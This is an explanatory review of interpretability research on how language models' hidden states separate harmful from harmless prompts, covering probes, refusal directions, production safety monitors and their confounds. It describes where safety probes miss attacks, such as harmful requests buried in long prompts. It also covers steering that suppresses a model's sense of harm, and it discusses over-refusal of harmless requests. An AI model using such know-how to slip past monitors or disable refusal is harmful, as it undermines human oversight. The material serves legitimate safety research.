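After the first layer of Mistral, the SVM barely beats guessing at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, while the small neural network gets almost everything right. The distinction may not yet be linear at that depth. The SVM's default settings also penalise large weights, which makes short vectors hard to separate, and states tend to be short before many layers have added to them. Some of the SVM's improvement from layer to layer may therefore come from the vectors getting longer.

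The SVM scored 31.3% on the embeddings of all ten models. With the chat template, every prompt has the same last embedding, so the classifier can only give one answer. Identical vectors leave nothing to overfit, so the low score can't show that the classifiers don't overfit, although Zhou and colleagues take it as evidence of this. Their second check is more convincing. They gave the harmless prompts arbitrary labels, and accuracy on held-out prompts stayed near 50% for most models.

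The jump after the first layer can occur even if the model hasn't recognised harm. The first attention block can add a weighted average of the prompt's word vectors to the state at the last position. This state then shows roughly which words the prompt contains, and a classifier can use that because datasets of harmful requests use different words from a chatbot's sample questions.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same classifiers to tell harmless prompts written by GPT-4 from harmless prompts written by Claude, on very similar topics. Accuracy averaged 94% to 97% across the layers, depending on the model and format. Claude's prompts were longer (13.9 tokens on average, against 9.8), but they couldn't establish whether length explained the accuracy. Since the classifiers can identify which model wrote a harmless prompt this reliably, 95% accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts from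 different sources is weak evidence that early layers represent ethics.

The high scores on jailbreak prompts have a similar problem. A classifier could pick out these prompts by the conspicuous traces of the attack alone, such as a suffix of garbled text or an elaborate role-play. The scores therefore don't establish Zhou and colleagues' inference that the early layers still represent the harm in jailbreak prompts.

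### From early recognition to the first word of a refusal

Early recognition is the first of three stages in one account. Zhou and colleagues studied the other two with the logit lens, which shows the tokens a layer's state would produce if the model stopped there. In the first few layers of Llama 2 7B Chat, the output was meaningless. Between about layers 16 and 24, harmful prompts began to produce tokens they describe as emotionally negative, and harmless prompts produced positive ones. In the last layers, these tokens gave way to the opening words of the model's refusal or answer.

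"Emotion" is a loose name for what Zhou and colleagues found. They explain that the labels describe whether the reply will accept or refuse. The negative list includes "sorry", "cannot", "unable" and "illegal", and the positive list includes "sure", "certainly" and "step". The middle stage therefore looks more like an early form of the reply than a feeling about the request. The lens works poorly in early layers, so the model may start forming the reply before layer 16 in a way that the lens can't show.

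The corresponding base models didn't produce these tokens in the middle layers. Llama 2 7B, for example, gave tokens such as "answer" for both harmful and harmless prompts. This difference is the basis for the claim that safety training links an existing distinction to refusal.

To compare chat models, Zhou and colleagues measured how often different harmful prompts produced the same guesses at a given layer. They listed the $k$ highest-ranked tokens for each prompt and found the $k$ tokens that appeared on the most lists. If $q_j$ is the share of prompts with the $j$-th most common token on their list, the consistency of the layer is

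$$\frac{q_1 + q_2 + \cdots + q_k}{k}$$

Consistency equals 1 if every prompt gives the same $k$ tokens. With $k = 5$, it averaged 0.81 over eight middle layers in Llama 2 13B Chat, where jailbreak prompts succeeded 1% of the time, and 0.25 in Vicuna 7B, where they succeeded 65% of the time. Across seven models, consistency had a correlation of −0.81 with the success of jailbreak prompts and −0.52 with the success of plain harmful requests. With only seven models, a correlation of −0.52 could easily be due to chance. Even the stronger correlation may reflect how thoroughly each developer trained its model to refuse, since such training would presumably both raise consistency and make attacks succeed less often.

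### A cosine that stays near zero until layer 8

Some measures put the separation later. In the t-SNE plots that Zhou and colleagues made from their own data, the classes had a clear boundary only after eight or nine layers in most models. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, report a similar depth for a different quantity. They fit Fisher's direction $v_l$ separately at each layer and compute its cosine with the last-token state:

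$$p_l = \frac{x^{(l)} \cdot v_l}{|x^{(l)}|\,|v_l|}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the state points exactly along the harm direction, and a value of 0 would mean that the two are perpendicular. The sequence $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_L$ is the prompt's *trajectory*. The direction is refitted at every layer, so a rising trajectory doesn't follow one fixed direction through the network.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the cosines for harmful prompts stayed near zero until about layer 8, then rose steadily through the middle layers and reached 0.4 or more at the end. The cosines for harmless prompts stayed near zero or moved up and down without a trend. Mohammad and Bayazıt found the same pattern in Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 8B. They fitted the directions on WildGuardMix, a large set of labelled prompts that includes jailbreak attempts.

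The near-zero average for harmless prompts was observed in these models and doesn't follow from the method. The paper's proof sketch relies on the claim that $v_l$ is perpendicular to the difference between the class averages, but Fisher's method can't produce such a direction if the averages differ, because it finds a direction along which they are far apart.

The paper also reports an *onset layer*, the first layer at which a prompt's cosine passes a threshold taken from the training data. In Llama, the average onset layer was 7.4 for jailbreak prompts, 9.1 for requests involving violence, 14.2 for direct harmful requests and 19.4 for social stereotypes. Mohammad and Bayazıt say the rise for jailbreaks is steady because these prompts conceal their intent at first and reveal it step by step.

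This explanation wrongly assumes that later words in the prompt are processed in later layers. The last position can draw on the whole prompt from the first attention block onwards, so a request hidden in the final sentence is available as early as one in the opening sentence. The explanation also doesn't fit the onset figures well. If concealment slowed the rise, the separation should begin later for jailbreaks than for direct requests, but it begins earlier. The directions may reflect the unusual style of jailbreak prompts as well as their intent.

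### How Li and colleagues located "safety layers"

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a short run of consecutive middle layers, called *safety layers*, as crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) summarises the two steps Li, Yao and colleagues used to find these layers.

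The first step is to compare prompts in pairs, without fitting a direction. At each layer, this means computing the cosine between the vectors for two harmless prompts, and between those for a harmless and a harmful prompt, then averaging each over many pairs. Plotted across layers, the averages form two curves. The curves begin to diverge where harmful prompts start to differ from harmless ones by more than harmless prompts usually differ from each other. This gives a rough range of layers where the separation begins.

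The second step refines the range using over-refusal, the model's tendency to refuse some harmless questions. Li and colleagues expected that scaling the parameters of the safety layers would change how the model responds to these questions, and they used the changes to set the boundaries. Unlike the cosine curves, this step changes the model itself, so it gives some evidence that the chosen layers affect refusal. But scaling a layer's parameters alters everything the layer does, so it can't show that the layer's specific function is to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts.

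*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats the pairwise comparison, using harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from jailbreak attacks. The harmless–harmful curve diverged from the harmless–harmless curve in every chat model tested. The curves showed no gap in the lower layers, and the paper concludes from this that those layers process the two kinds of query identically and can't identify malicious content.

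That conclusion conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' results. If a model processed harmful and harmless prompts identically up to layer 4, no classifier could tell their states apart in those layers, but the SVM did so for Llama 3 8B with 99.6% accuracy.

### Why a probe can succeed where the cosine is near zero

A probe's AUROC depends on the difference between the classes relative to the spread within each class, while the cosine with the harm direction depends on that difference relative to the total length of the state. Suppose projections onto the harm direction are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both classes, with an average of 0 for harmless prompts and $g$ for harmful prompts. The AUROC then depends only on $g/\sigma$. The average cosine for harmful prompts is roughly $g/|x|$, where $|x|$ is the length of the state, and doesn't depend on $\sigma$.

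Early in the network, most of the activation vector's length may have nothing to do with the request. Every templated prompt has the same embedding at the last position, and the first few layers add relatively little that is specific to the prompt. A small but very consistent difference can then separate harmful and harmless prompts almost perfectly, even if it makes up only a few per cent of the vector.

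The pairwise comparison is even less sensitive to small differences. For two vectors of equal length,

$$\cos(x, y) = 1 - \frac{|x-y|^2}{2|x|^2}$$

If harmful and harmless states also have the same covariance, averaging over pairs puts the harmless–harmful curve below the harmless–harmless curve by

$$\frac{|\delta|^2}{2|x|^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in means. Because both quantities are squared, a difference worth 3% of the state's length lowers the cosine by less than 0.0005. On a plot with an axis from 0 to 1, the curves would lie on top of each other.

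The following invented example has the same AUROC in an early and a late layer. It assumes that $\delta$ points along the harm direction.

| Quantity | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the state, $\lvert x\rvert$ | 10 | 100 |
| Difference between class averages, $g$ | 0.3 | 40 |
| Standard deviation within a class, $\sigma$ | 0.1 | 13.3 |
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Average cosine for harmful prompts | 0.03 | 0.40 |
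| Gap between the pairwise curves | 0.00045 | 0.08 |

A probe would perform equally well on these two layers. But the trajectory would rise steeply from the first to the second, and the pairwise curves would diverge only in the second.

Mohammad and Bayazıt's results suggest that the early layers of real models also hold usable information. They refitted the harm directions on five random subsets of the data, and at layer 4 of Llama the directions had an average pairwise cosine of 0.984. The subsets shared most of their prompts, which inflates the figure, but directions fitted to noise would probably agree less. A classifier that used only the trajectory up to layer 10 had an average F1 of 80.4 across eight test sets, compared with 84.9 for the layers from 22 onwards and 86.3 for all layers. These differences are much smaller than the change in cosine. However, a classifier built on random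 directions reached 77.2, so the fitted early directions improved on random ones by only a few points.

The late rise in the cosine means that more of the state lies along the direction that separates the classes. One reason may be that the model is preparing its reply. In the last layers, the state at the final position has to favour the opening of either a refusal or an answer. If the model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers most of the harmless ones, a direction fitted to harm labels will also include this difference. A cosine of 0.4 at the end could therefore partly measure whether the model is about to refuse.

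### Harder prompts and a valley in Qwen2.5

Linear probes sometimes reach their best accuracy only in later layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *NeuroBreak*, a visual tool for studying jailbreaks, and report that probe accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. They conclude that early layers capture limited semantic information.

NeuroBreak's probes had a different task from the one Zhou and colleagues set. They were trained on 3,600 prompts and tested on 400, all from the part of the SALAD-Bench safety dataset in which attacks have modified the questions. Because every prompt had been modified, the probes couldn't separate harmful from harmless prompts by detecting whether an attack was present. With 400 test prompts, sampling error is at most about four percentage points, so it alone doesn't explain the 17-point improvement. It is less clear what the improvement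 measures, because the paper doesn't specify exactly how these prompts were labelled as harmful or harmless. Elsewhere it divides them into successful and failed attacks. If the probes used the same division, they were predicting the model's reply, which early layers may not yet have determined.

Llorente-Saguer found that harmful and harmless prompts are harder to separate in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 0.5B. Using max-pooled vectors of bare prompts, the difference in means and the Soft-AUC direction both fell below 0.80 AUROC across layers 2 to 20 of the model's 24, then recovered near the end. The base model, the instruct model and the variant altered to stop refusing all showed this drop. In Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, both directions stayed above 0.92 from the early layers on.

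Over the same layers, a different score stayed above 0.95. This was the angle between the prompt's vector and a fitted direction $w$,

$$s = \arccos\!\left(\frac{x \cdot w}{|x|\,|w|}\right)$$

Unlike an ordinary projection, the formula divides by the length of $x$. If vectors in the valley vary greatly in length for reasons unrelated to harm, that variation would add noise to the projection but mostly cancel out of the angle. Llorente-Saguer doesn't test this explanation. Mohammad and Bayazıt provide some indirect support, since dividing by length raised their F1 for Llama from 84.5 to 86.3.

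Changing the extraction protocol also removes most of the valley. At layer 12 of the Qwen2.5 instruct model, well inside the valley, the difference in means reached an AUROC of 0.990 on the last token of templated prompts. Max pooling over templated prompts gave 0.929 at the same layer with the Soft-AUC direction. The model's middle layers therefore still represented the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. The combination of max pooling, bare prompts and a length-sensitive score had obscured it, and on its own could make it seem that the distinction was present early, disappeared and returned at layer 21.

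### Information that later layers may not use

A high probe score in layer 4 doesn't show that any later block uses the distinction. Training adjusts the probe's thousands of weights using labels that the model never receives. The probe's accuracy would be the same whether a block in layer 15 used the distinction or no block did.

A high cosine with the harm direction shows that a large part of the state lies along a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. It doesn't show that the next block uses that direction, because the block's output may depend mostly on a much smaller component. The block could also use the harm direction when the cosine is low, since large weights along it could amplify a component that makes up only 3% of the state.

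Interventions give more direct evidence. Arditi and colleagues chose the layers for their refusal directions based on how the directions affected refusal, and Weng and colleagues separated the contributions of early attention from those of late MLP blocks. Zhou and colleagues intervened on middle-layer states, which changed how often chat models answered harmful prompts. This result supports the later stages of their account, but they have no comparable test for the early layers, where their classifiers did well.

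Mohammad and Bayazıt intervened on the harm direction at different depths in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In both models, this had a large effect on refusal in the middle layers, where the cosine was rising fastest, and a much smaller effect at layer 4 or layer 30. The effect was smaller at layer 30 even though the cosine was highest in that part of the network, possibly because earlier blocks had already used the information to write a refusal along other directions.

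## Whether the separation reflects harm or surface wording

Llorente-Saguer reports that every harmful request in AdvBench ends in a full stop, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca instructions end in any punctuation. A rule based only on the last character would therefore separate the two sets almost perfectly, and a probe trained on them could be using the same rule. If the probe takes the last token of a bare prompt, its input is the hidden state at a full stop for harmful prompts and almost always at a word for harmless ones.

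The punctuation rule fails on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, because none of their prompts in the same count end in punctuation and it would label them all harmless. Stripping the punctuation, as Llorente-Saguer did, removes this cue but leaves differences in vocabulary, topic and sentence form. A probe's success in separating two sets of prompts is evidence that the model represents harm only to the extent that such differences can't explain it.

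### What the probes in *False Sense of Security* had learned

In *False Sense of Security*, Cheng Wang and colleagues looked for these cues in seven instruct models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine on the last-token state from the final layer. Its accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same collections.

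The classifier was then trained on Alpaca, a general instruction set, and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On sources it had not seen, it still correctly labelled 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another general instruction set, but it detected at most 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier trained with ForbiddenQuestions detected 0% and 1.2%, respectively.

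A classifier that had learned nothing would get about half of them right, so a score of zero means it had learned a pattern that gave the wrong answer every time. That pattern may be sentence form. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A classifier that had learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would fail in this way. Llorente-Saguer's direction did much better on HarmBench, but it was fitted to AdvBench, where the harmful prompts have the same form as the harmless ones.

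Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold on test sets that contain only one class. A downward shift in all the scores on new data would sharply reduce accuracy on harmful prompts, even if those prompts still scored above the harmless ones. The results therefore show that these classifiers are poor detectors on new data, but are weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain.

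Wang and colleagues compared the probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which doesn't use hidden states. It counts the words and short word sequences in a prompt and picks the class that makes those counts more likely. On data similar to its training data, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of collections. A probe's 99% accuracy on the same data therefore can't show that the probe uses more than word counts, although it may.

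In the third experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes should have labelled these cleaned prompts harmless, but across three models, four collections of harmful prompts and two of harmless ones, they labelled 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts harmful.

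To find out what the probes were responding to, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts while keeping their innocent meaning. The probes then labelled only 0% to 17% of them harmful. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned *instructional patterns*, the typical phrasing of a harmful request. The probes also labelled as harmful 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, a second cue that the researchers call *trigger words*.

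The recovery after rewording is not clear evidence for instructional patterns. For the cleaning step, GPT-4o was told to choose substitutes that looked or sounded like the original words, and one example in its prompt turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", so some of the cleaned prompts are strange English. Rewording would change the phrasing and also fix the strange English, and either could explain the recovery.

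The failures persisted when Wang and colleagues took states from the first or middle layer, used logistic regression or a small neural network, or switched to base models. They take this as a sign that the problem is inherent to probing. However, none of these changes removed the cues from the training data, so every classifier could still rely on them.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe. The models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench correctly, and Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harm but that the probes don't detect this understanding. The inference may well be right, but these are the original prompts, which can also be classified by counting words. The cleaned prompts would have been a better test of the models too.

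### When both classes use the same alarming words

XSTest's safe prompts look harmful, so they should be harder to separate from harmful prompts than ordinary Alpaca instructions are. Llorente-Saguer's directions separated them with an average AUROC of 0.975 to 0.998, depending on the harmful source, and for every source this was higher than the figure against Alpaca. Sentence form may again have helped, because most of XSTest's safe prompts are questions, while the harmful prompts came from other collections and are mostly instructions.

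Taking both the safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest avoids this problem, because its unsafe prompts were written as close counterparts of the safe ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses this approach with four base models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each probe was a logistic regression on the average state of the last eight tokens. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing one or two kinds of safe prompt and their unsafe counterparts, and always tested the probe on a group left out of its training.

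The probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931. The best of several text-only classifiers, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. A classifier using single words reached 0.679, and one using prompt length did no better than chance. The probe beat the best text-only classifier in all eight groups for all four models. So the hidden states of these models, which have had no chat training, carry information about harm that simple counts of words or characters don't capture.

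Tsatsos then applied the same classifiers to OR-Bench, which contains 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The probes' scores fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. For Llama 3.1 8B the advantage was only 0.03, and the confidence intervals overlapped. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests, at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, and 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful. Some of those harmless requests may be mislabelled, since OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, but labelling errors probably don't explain a rate of about a third. The probes apparently respond to harmful-sounding wording as well as to harm.

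### Pairs matched on topic

A stricter test holds the topic fixed and changes only what the user asks for. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built 450 pairs of requests this way. One request might ask for help adapting a malicious program for unauthorised use, and its partner for help analysing the program during an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. The labels describe the request as written. No one can tell from a hidden state whether a user who mentions an authorised investigation is telling the truth.

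Llorente-Saguer's method finds a direction by taking the difference in means between AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, with max pooling and no final punctuation. Schwarz applied it with small changes to five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then tested the resulting directions, unchanged, on the main set of 70 pairs. The table also shows classifiers trained on other data. Each range in it covers the models or classifier types tested.

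| Input | Training data | AUROC, AdvBench against safe XSTest | AUROC, 70 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, difference in means | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Text only | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Hidden states, whitened difference in means | Separate labelled collection | – | 0.945–0.974 |
| Hidden states, three classifier types | Matched pairs | – | 0.980–0.995 |
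| Text only, words or characters | Matched pairs | – | 0.954–0.955 |

The first row shows how much the broad comparison overstates how well a direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The threshold from that comparison caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but it also flagged 69% to 99% of their harmless partners. The same threshold flagged just 0% to 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, so a researcher who checked only XSTest would have thought the probe was precise.

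Still, the direction captures more than topic. Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. The scores overlapped because some topics generally score higher than others, so a harmless question about malware can easily score above a harmful request about a milder-sounding topic. The text-only classifiers, trained on the same prompts, fell almost to chance.

Three more flexible types of classifier, also trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, made the opposite mistake. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless partners but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

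Wang and colleagues' experiments don't show whether a probe fails because the hidden states lack the distinction or because its training data never required the probe to learn it. The lower rows of the table bear on this question. Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs from the main set, and they separated held-out pairs almost perfectly and reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two further sets of pairs. The hidden states therefore contained the distinction, at least in the three models he tested this way.

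But text-only classifiers trained on the pairs did nearly as well, and combining them with predictions from hidden states brought no clear improvement. Requests for legitimate work probably share words such as "analyse" or "detect", which a classifier can learn once the harmful and harmless prompts are matched on topic. Matching prevents classifiers from relying on topic, but they may still rely on wording, particularly when language models write the pairs to a fixed set of criteria.

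The whitened difference in means gives perhaps the most encouraging result for probes. Like Fisher's discriminant, it corrects for the spread within each class. Schwarz fitted it to requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, which included none of the matched pairs, and it scored the harmful request higher in all 70 pairs. Broader training data and a better fitting method therefore recovered most of the distinction. A text-only classifier trained on the same requests would show how much of the improvement depends on hidden states.

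### Probes for deployed models

Companies that use probes on real traffic care more about what a probe misses or wrongly flags than about what it represents. Their results are still useful here because their data is more varied than in most academic studies.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Security experts collected harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as one asking how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The table compares a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens, the more complex probe that the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the request.

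| Test data | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
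| Conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

All three classifiers raised far more false alarms on harmless security requests than on ordinary prompts. The prompted model, which can interpret the whole text, did worst. The difficulty probes have with alarming but harmless prompts must therefore come partly from the task itself. Earlier, human annotators also agreed only moderately on which requests were harmful.

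The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, probably because the harmful request was such a small part of the text. Surface wording likely had little to do with it. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, and Kramár and colleagues made the long attacks in a similar way. In a prompt that long, a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes about 0.01% of the average. The selected probe instead averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts, although its training included no long prompts.

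Taking the maximum token score can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score. One probe that used the highest-scoring tokens missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones. Training on long prompts can also reduce missed attacks. It cut the share of long attacks missed by a probe with learned token weights from 88% to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost.

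These results weaken one step in Wang and colleagues' argument. They reason that if hidden states encoded a stable notion of harm, a probe's accuracy shouldn't fall so sharply on new data. It fell sharply here too, but using a different pooling rule on the same model restored most of the lost accuracy.

Anthropic's system monitors whole exchanges, including the reply, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the states from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe was competitive with small separate classifiers at detecting harmful exchanges, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Its scores also agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The hidden states apparently supplied some information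 that the separate classifiers didn't use, but that information may not have been about harm.

In the production version, the probe selects which exchanges go to a second classifier. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. During a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. Roughly 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged were therefore not marked for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues could accept this because a flag from the probe doesn't block a reply on its own. Not every flag means the model recognised a dangerous request.

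### The controls a convincing study needs

The easiest check is a text-only baseline, which should use the same training and test prompts as the probe. Its score depends heavily on the task. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreak detection, which leaves little room for hidden states to improve the result. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applied the same kind of control to a different question, when a safety classifier misses unsafe content. A probe on the classifier's internal states caught at least 21.6 percentage points more of the missed items than the text-only control in all six combinations of classifier and dataset. However, a weak baseline can make a probe look more informative than it is. Beating a word count shows only that the model combines words, which any competent language model does.

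Shuffling the labels can reveal a faulty split between training and test data, because a probe trained on random labels should not do well on held-out prompts. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers passed a version of this test for most models, but a probe that detects full stops would also pass, scoring 50% with random labels and 99% with the real ones. Testing whether the probe can separate two collections of harmless prompts can catch this kind of confound. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe at layer 8 did this with an AUROC of 0.866, higher than its 0.643 for separating harmful from harmless prompts, so it was mostly detecting which collection a prompt came from.

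A probe can rank the harmful request higher in most matched pairs just because harmful requests score higher on average. So Schwarz shuffled the harmless partners at random within each category and recalculated the ranking. For four of the five models, the true pairs gave a clearly stronger result than the shuffled ones, which suggests that the scores also reflect differences between requests on the same topic. The result for Qwen2.5 32B was borderline (p = 0.0504).

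A probe should be tested, without changing its threshold, on datasets whose harmful and harmless prompts both differ from those in its training data. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. AUROC does not show this failure because it does not depend on a single threshold. Reporting both AUROC and the detection rate at the original threshold shows whether a probe no longer separates harmful from harmless prompts or only needs recalibrating.

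Finally, when harmful requests are rare, a probe needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a probe catches 80% of them while flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 80 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Measuring lower rates takes many more harmless prompts than most studies use. Three of Schwarz's five directions flagged none of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, but the 95% confidence interval for their true false-alarm rate extends to 1.5%, 30 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's system marked for refusal.

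## Harmfulness at the end of the instruction, refusal at the template tokens

A chat model may answer a harmful request because its hidden states don't represent the harm, or because they represent it without triggering a refusal. Refusal rates don't distinguish between these failures, but *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the two call for opposite remedies. The first requires more or better safety data, and the second requires repairing the link between the representation of harm and the reply.

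Nor can hidden states from ordinary prompt sets, where harmfulness and refusal almost always match. Suppose that the hidden state at some position has the form

$$x = c + h\,a + r\,b$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and $r$ is 1 if the model goes on to refuse and 0 if it answers. The vector $c$ is common to all prompts, $a$ represents harm and $b$ represents refusal. If the model refuses 98% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones, the difference in means is

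$$\delta = a + 0.96\,b$$

This direction mixes harm and refusal in almost equal parts. A probe would work nearly as well if the state contained only $a$ or only $b$, so the probe's accuracy can't show which one the model represents.

### Which cluster the odd cases join

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, released in July 2025 and presented at NeurIPS that year) separates harmfulness from refusal by using two less common groups of prompts, harmful ones that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. None of the prompts contain wording designed to obtain compliance. The study covers instruct models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

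Zhao and colleagues read the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction, $t_{\text{inst}}$, and at the last token of the whole prompt, $t_{\text{post-inst}}$, which is also the last post-instruction token. In the yoga prompt for Llama 3, these are the full stop after "health" and the double line break before the reply. The model can attend to the entire request from both positions.

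At each layer, they compare an odd prompt's state $x$ with two cluster centres, $\mu_{RH}$ for refused harmful prompts and $\mu_{AN}$ for accepted harmless ones. Using cosine similarity, the score is

$$s = \cos(x, \mu_{RH}) - \cos(x, \mu_{AN})$$

A positive score means that the prompt is closer to the refused harmful cluster. The odd groups changed sides between the two positions:

| Position | Accepted harmful prompts join | Refused harmless prompts join |
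|---|---|---|
| Last instruction token | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Last prompt token | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The clusters therefore follow harmfulness at the end of the instruction and the model's behaviour at the end of the template.

In the simple model above, an accepted harmful prompt has the state $c + a$. If we ignore the few exceptions in each cluster, its straight-line distance is $|b|$ from the refused harmful centre and $|a|$ from the accepted harmless centre. It therefore falls in the harmful cluster when $a$ is longer than $b$, and in the harmless cluster when $b$ is longer. The experiment shows only which component is larger at each position, so the last prompt token may still carry information about harm, and the last instruction token may carry some about refusal.

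This pattern may arise because the model predicts different things at these positions. At the end of the instruction, it predicts what comes next in the user's turn, which could be another sentence. It doesn't need to start a refusal or an answer until the last prompt token, where it predicts the first token of the reply.

Zhao and colleagues began by observing that instruct models refuse far fewer harmful prompts when the template tokens after the instruction are missing. They infer that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens. But removing the tokens also departs from the format used in safety training, which could reduce refusals wherever they form.

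They then checked neighbouring positions, including every post-instruction token and the last few tokens of the instruction. The last instruction token was the only position where both odd groups fell with prompts of the same harmfulness in all three models. This criterion is strict, since a neighbouring token could fail it because of a single model.

*SafeDepth* (2026), a later paper, reports an AUROC of 0.946 for harmfulness at layer 16. It also describes a case in which replacing only the last input token's state at that layer changed whether the model refused, even though the prompt stayed the same and the model still understood the task. This is direct evidence, though from a single example, that the state at the last position affects the reply.

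In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a PCA plot of layer 12 shows refused harmless prompts among accepted ones, which resembles the result at the last instruction token. But the plot mainly separates five tasks, so a prompt would probably land near others from the same task whether or not the model refused it.

### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues note that their interpretation of the last prompt token could be wrong if the model misclassifies the odd prompts. If the model represents an accepted harmful prompt as harmless by the time it reaches the template, the prompt's state will join the harmless cluster even if that position encodes only harmfulness. The prompts cluster correctly at the end of the instruction, which is evidence against this explanation, but later computation could still reverse the classification.

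The researchers tested what the directions do by steering the models with them. They computed the harmfulness direction as a difference in means at the last instruction token, and took the refusal direction from the last prompt token. Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless prompts made the models refuse. This result doesn't show that the two directions represent different things, because a model should refuse both when a request seems harmful and when it is pushed to produce words of refusal.

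The two explanations predict different answers in the reply inversion task. The prompt contains a user's request, such as one about making a cake, followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A vector that makes the cake request seem harmful should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while one that promotes words of refusal should keep it at "No".

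For a harmful request, the unsteered answer is "Certainly", and subtracting the harmfulness direction should change it to "No". The slides by Zhao and colleagues give these two examples:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

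There is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction changes how harmful the model represents a request to be. The vector changed the answer about the cake from "No" and also made the models refuse ordinary requests. Promoting refusal words would explain only the refusals, and promoting agreement would explain only the changed answer.

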